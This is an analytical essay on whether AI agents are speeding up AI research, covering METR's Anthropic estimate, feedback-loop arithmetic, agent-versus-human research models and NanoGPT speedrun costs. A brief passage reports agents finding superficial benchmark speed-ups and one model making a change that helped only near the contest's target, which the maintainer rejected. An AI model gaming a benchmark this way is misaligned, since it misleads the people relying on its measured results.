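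Evidence from other companies gives another reason for caution. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which found that more than 700 software companies produced 30% more lines of code after introducing coding agents, but didn't complete significantly more tasks or release significantly more software. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%, because people still did most of the reviewing. Anthropic has had the same problem with human review, though its increase in code is far larger, and research code doesn't always need the checks that a commercial product does.

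Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5, and notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.5 makes research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

### Has progress as a whole sped up?

If AI were already driving a self-sustaining acceleration, the overall pace of progress should keep rising. Epoch AI looked for this in four measures of capability and found that three of them, including its index, had sped up compared with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. But a pair of straight lines predicted the data best, which means that progress became faster once, seemingly because of models that reason at length before answering, and then continued at a steady pace.

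Anthropic said for most of 2026 that its pace of research hadn't doubled. In April, it described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In its August risk report, it said that AI made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version of the report gave a less certain answer, with a central estimate just under 2. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

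METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company, from August to October, with access to results from unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about 2, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate.

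This is the best evidence so far of a large effect on actual progress, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

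The estimate also depends on the method and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Without unreleased models, the same data could show a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index measures tasks that are easy to check.

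The second caveat matters because Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help the rest of the economy, and include only the narrow ones in their condition. The loop could therefore become self-sustaining for coding and optimisation while progress in less well-defined work continued at its old pace. In that case, a fast-rising index of easily checked tasks would be a reasonable guide to the loop but a poor guide to AI's effects elsewhere.

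METR's figure implies more uplift than most of the direct studies found. If software and compute each provided half of past progress, and compute kept growing as before, software progress would have to become three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. With Greenblatt's weights, researchers would have to be about seven times as productive. That is between the fourfold figure from Anthropic's March poll and the twelvefold figure from October, but far above Kwa's 2.5. Either uplift rose quickly after the spring, or part of the measured acceleration has another cause.

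### How strong a loop does a doubling imply?

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Call the product of the three terms p. One index point gained from outside inputs, such as more chips, eventually leads to another p points through better research, which lead to p² more, and so on. The total is

1 + p + p² + ... = 1/(1−p)

If p stays at 0.5, progress eventually becomes twice as fast as it would be without the loop and stays that fast as long as the outside inputs keep growing at their usual rates. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a p between 0.23 and 0.67. The calibration with fourfold uplift gives a p of 0.56, or 0.31 after adjusting for labour's weight. At 0.31, progress would eventually be 1.4 times as fast as without the loop.

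The eventual speed-up grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the same increase in p matters more when p is already high. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the eventual speed-up from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the speed-up from 5 to 10.

However, the pace takes years to reach these levels because each round of research takes time, so a doubling within a year would suggest a much stronger loop. If λ is 0.6, r is 1, and software and compute contribute equally at first, p would have to be about 0.9 for the pace to double in a year, starting from no AI contribution. If AI caused most of the acceleration METR measured, and did so only through this loop, Anthropic could be quite close to the threshold.

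A company can also get a sudden increase more simply, by moving a large amount of compute from other uses to coding agents, as OpenAI did when it raised their share of its research compute 100-fold in six months. This raises research effort at once, even if the agents don't improve. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because the agents run on inference compute. Such shifts can't continue for long, though, because the agents' share can't exceed 100%. To separate the effect of better models from the effect of more compute, we would need to know how much faster Anthropic's progress would have been if it had given its new models only as much compute as it gave the old ones.

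## Where do the models misdescribe what AI agents now contribute?

The calculations so far count AI either as help for human researchers or as extra researchers. Cunningham and Shetty argue that neither description fits the AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing code, running it and acting on the results. Acceleration models leave out the advances that agents already make without people. Replacement models treat AI as a full substitute for human researchers, but today's agents can't fully replace them, no matter how many copies a company runs.

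According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person worked. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, total research effort would have been about four times that of the staff alone. But running time is a poor measure of useful work, and neither kind of model provides a way to determine how much of it to count as research effort.

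Cunningham and Shetty also object that both families of models reduce the state of knowledge to one number, A. Suppose two teams each make the same algorithm 10% faster, one by adjusting its settings and the other by inventing a new method. A is the same in both cases. But if agents are good at adjusting settings, they can now do much more for the second team than for the first, which has already made the easy adjustments.

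### What agents have found on their own

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training code for a small language model. Over about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Cunningham and Shetty report that together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had worked on the code himself without finding these changes. He considers all of them real improvements but doesn't call them groundbreaking research. Most of the changes Cunningham and Shetty describe were small adjustments. Some were to the random seed, where luck is an obvious explanation for any improvement.

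Agents have also improved code that large companies depend on. Google reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve agent had sped up an important piece of the training code for its Gemini models by 23%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule computing jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

Such gains can be compared with human ones in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. METR (2026) sorted the records by how obvious each idea was. Four records were credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. One of these agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for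 months.

The deepest human contribution was Muon, a new method for updating a model's parameters during training. It cut training time by 21%, and the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. But the less original changes, those classed as shallow or moderate, together made training about 21 times as fast, while all the deeper ones added a further factor of only about 1.5. A deep idea may still be worth far more outside the contest than its effect on the record suggests.

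Four records can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. METR points out that recent human records look much the same, and that nobody knows how much the human partners guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, agents did better than human experts when both had small budgets, but the experts did better when both had large ones. Those agents are now old, but in a July 2026 note for METR (2026), Cunningham still thought that agents' progress levelled off sooner than people's on most tasks. His example was also RE-Bench, and he added that the pattern could change.

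Open-ended research seems harder for agents than optimisation. Karpathy found his agents hesitant with open-ended ideas, and Cunningham and Shetty cite several benchmarks in which agents found superficial ways to speed up code but didn't discover new algorithms. In one case, an agent made a program 142 times as fast by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to an existing library.

If agents were finding many improvements, public discoveries should be speeding up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp acceleration for security vulnerabilities and some acceleration in mathematics, but no dramatic change for optimisations. AI companies may be keeping their best optimisations to themselves, so the public record is only weak evidence about what happens inside them.

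### A model in which agents have limited reach

Cunningham and Shetty propose a model in which improvements are like apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents pick faster but can reach only the lower ones. Let q be the share of improvements within agents' reach, x_H and x_A the spending on people and on agents, and s_H and s_A the speed at which each finds improvements per unit of spending. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

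unfound = q · e^(−s_H·x_H − s_A·x_A) + (1−q) · e^(−s_H·x_H)

The part with q covers improvements that either people or agents could find. The part with 1−q covers improvements that only people could find, so spending on agents doesn't reduce it.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of improvements and search five times as fast as people for the same money. Set s_H to 1 and s_A to 5. A company should start with agents, because the first dollar spent on them finds three times as much as a dollar spent on people (0.6 × 5 = 3). It should switch to people once an extra dollar would find equally much either way. That happens when spending on agents reaches

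x_A = ln[q·(s_A − s_H) / ((1−q)·s_H)] / s_A = ln(6)/5 ≈ 0.36

By then the agents have found half of all the improvements, which is five sixths of those they can reach. People would have needed about 0.69 units of spending to find as many, so using agents has saved about 0.33 units. With another 0.36 units of spending, agents would find only a further 8% of all improvements, while people would find 15%.

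| Total spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 10% | 24% |
| 0.36 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 59% | 71% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 90% |

After the switch, people find the same fraction of the remaining improvements per unit of spending as they would have without agents. The agents have moved research forward once, but they haven't made it faster afterward. In the acceleration and replacement models, by contrast, better AI keeps raising the pace of research for as long as researchers use it.

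A new generation of agents that can reach more of the possible improvements produces another jump. If it arrives just after the switch to spending on people and can reach 80% of improvements, the agents find half of those that remained with another 0.36 units of spending. After that, it is better to spend on people again.

The value of an agent also depends on who worked on the algorithm before it. An agent can find many easy improvements that people missed, but a second agent of the same kind adds much less because the first has already made most of them. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's gain equals about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another, so both figures are rough guesses.

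They also connect the model to the idea production function. If λ is 1, the level of technology is

A = [ln(1/unfound)]^(1/β)

With people alone, the quantity in brackets rises in proportion to total spending, so the returns to research stay at 1/β. With agents alone and q at 0.6, the quantity cannot exceed ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, which people would reach with 0.92 units of spending. The returns to agents' work therefore fall towards zero, so no single value of r can describe both kinds of researcher.

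Agents can still cause a self-sustaining acceleration in this model if the improvements they find extend the reach of the next generation. Suppose each 1% of all improvements that agents find raises the next generation's reach by 1.5 steps on the tree, and each step contains 0.8% of the improvements. Every generation then gains 1.2 times as much reach as the one before. If higher steps contain only 0.5% each, each gain is 0.75 times the last, and progress by agents alone dies out. The outcome depends on how many improvements remain undiscovered at each level of difficulty, which is hard to know in advance.

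### How much is an agent's work worth?

METR (2026) used this model to define a new measure, an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress on a problem. In the example above, the horizon is about 0.9 units, but a company should stop spending on agents at 0.36 units. This is because the horizon compares total progress, while the decision to stop depends on the progress the next dollar would bring.

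METR went back to the NanoGPT speedrun to work out what human progress costs. Two leading contributors said that six of their records had taken about 140 hours and improved speed by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record, then raised its estimates to match what the contributors had said. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. All the human work on the contest since 2024 comes to about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000.

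The cost of a 1% gain stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This means β in the idea production function was close to 0, so improvements weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Earlier, when contributors were mostly copying known techniques, a 1% gain cost only about $200.

METR then let six AI models work alone on the code behind record 78, spending up to $10,000 on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300, a tiny fraction of the human total.

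Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equivalent to one or two human records. The contest's maintainer thought about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and about half of GPT-5.5's was good enough to include. At the human rate, those usable parts would have cost about $2,250 and $1,250 respectively. Some rejected changes worked only when the model was close to the target. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model at that point. But the maintainer's favourite change, a faster way to load the training data, also came from GPT-5.5.

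The agents probably wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR expects a cheaper setup wouldn't have changed the horizons much or raised the maximum gain. The estimate of human cost may be too low because it leaves out chips and the outside research that contributors built on. A higher estimate would make the horizons longer. Earlier agents had contributed to record 78, so fewer easy improvements were left.

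Models newer than those METR tested could do better. The news site The Decoder notes that METR's study didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The performance of the recent models in the study kept rising by roughly the same amount with each doubling of spending, well into the thousands of dollars. Returns therefore fell steeply, but the results don't show the hard limit in Cunningham and Shetty's equation.

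*Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark for speeding up AI infrastructure, provides later evidence on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With the same total computing time, one long run beat the best of two or four shorter runs in nine of twelve comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. For small, low-level pieces of code, the best of four short runs did about as well as one long run. So on larger problems, these agents could probably have made further improvements if the short runs had continued. But the comparisons didn't include people, so they can't show whether people would eventually overtake the agents.

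### Would the gains really come in jumps?

AI companies release new models so often that jumps in progress may be hard to see. If each year's improvements in agents eliminate half of the remaining inefficiencies, a single annual release would cause a jump, but twelve monthly updates would each remove about 6% of what remains, and the result would look like a steady acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty accept that total progress will probably look smooth for this reason. The apple-picking model and an acceleration model would predict visibly different progress only if companies stopped improving their agents. Progress would then return to the human pace in the apple-picking model but stay faster in an acceleration model.

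Cunningham and Shetty also recognise that human discoveries can create new work for agents. This is a bigger problem for the model because its equation fixes the number of improvements in advance. In 2024, a NanoGPT contributor borrowed from computer vision a way of connecting a network's layers. The change cut training time by 8%, and contributors kept building on it to set later records. Agents could do much of this kind of follow-up work.

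If every discovery that only people can make led to one equally valuable improvement that agents could find with almost no effort, research would progress twice as fast for as long as people kept making discoveries. This is again an acceleration model, with people as the bottleneck. One-off jumps would accurately describe progress only on old problems to which people no longer add much.

The apple-picking model also leaves out the help that agents give human researchers, which could produce a lasting speed-up for a company in addition to the temporary gains from agents working alone. Neither effect makes agents equivalent to researchers, so the objection to replacement models is stronger than the claim that progress will come in jumps.

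### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research effort as a single number because it implies that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

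Tadepalli uses the task model of Aghion and colleagues to separate two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute can do on those tasks. He holds the number of researchers and the amount of compute fixed, and lets AI's share of tasks approach but never reach 100%.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost for free, and the human tasks hold back research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so there is no more AI labour than before. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above 1:

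r_E = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

r_C = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / [(1−σ) × growth of research effort]

In recent data, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so r_E is 1.07. The efficiency figure combines the falling cost of running AI that reaches a fixed score on a science test with three estimates of progress in training.

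Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI has a 50% chance of completing it. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. These inputs give an r_C of 3.45 with σ at 0.61, and would still give about 1.35 with σ at 0.

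But these inputs also imply that better software alone automates about 69% of the remaining human tasks every year. In Kwa's forecast, which many economists would consider very fast, the figure is about 45%, even with growing compute included. METR's tasks come mostly from software and well-defined research, where AI does especially well, so r_C is probably too high for AI research as a whole.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs.

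| Which ratios are above 1? | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so he warns against reading it as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, since r_E was lower than r_C in 80% of simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

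The model leaves out experimental compute, which could change the answer. If compute provided half of past research effort and grew as fast as the research staff, and σ between labour and compute is 1, holding compute fixed would halve both ratios, to about 1.7 for r_C and 0.5 for r_E. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as just doing that task more efficiently. It could therefore understate the acceleration if better judgement leads to discoveries that people would never have made.

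Tadepalli's model explains why many weak agents can't replace a good researcher. It doesn't explain why agents run out of improvements to find, because every task must be repeated each period and the level of technology is still a single number. He criticises Cunningham and Shetty for treating AI labour as abundant. They do this in their self-improvement model, where each generation of agents finds everything it can reach. Their basic model includes the cost of searching, but not how better software would reduce it.

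### Better algorithms without broader progress

A model with a single measure of AI capability can also fail to distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Algorithmic progress needs only the narrow capabilities to sustain itself, so Cunningham and colleagues derive a separate condition for the broad ones.

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, better algorithms must keep improving them at a high enough rate. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the number of new improvements per year by 1.2%. Algorithmic progress then speeds up by itself, since 1.2 is above 1. But if the same 1% rise also weakens the effect of further algorithmic gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1. Their growth then slows down even while algorithms improve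 ever faster. This could happen if AI became very good at optimisation, where it can easily check its answers, but lacked the data to learn other kinds of work.

The same problem can arise within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce temporary growth spurts. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces total compute to 55% of the original amount. Another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5%. By Amdahl's law, training can become at most twice as efficient unless the other step improves too.

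Some algorithms also have natural limits. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Researchers have made some other algorithms many thousands of times as efficient, and may still be able to improve them a lot. AI progress could therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while agents work through improvements that are easy to test, such as faster code for running models. It could then slow down when most of the remaining work is designing new architectures, because testing an idea there takes a large, expensive training run.
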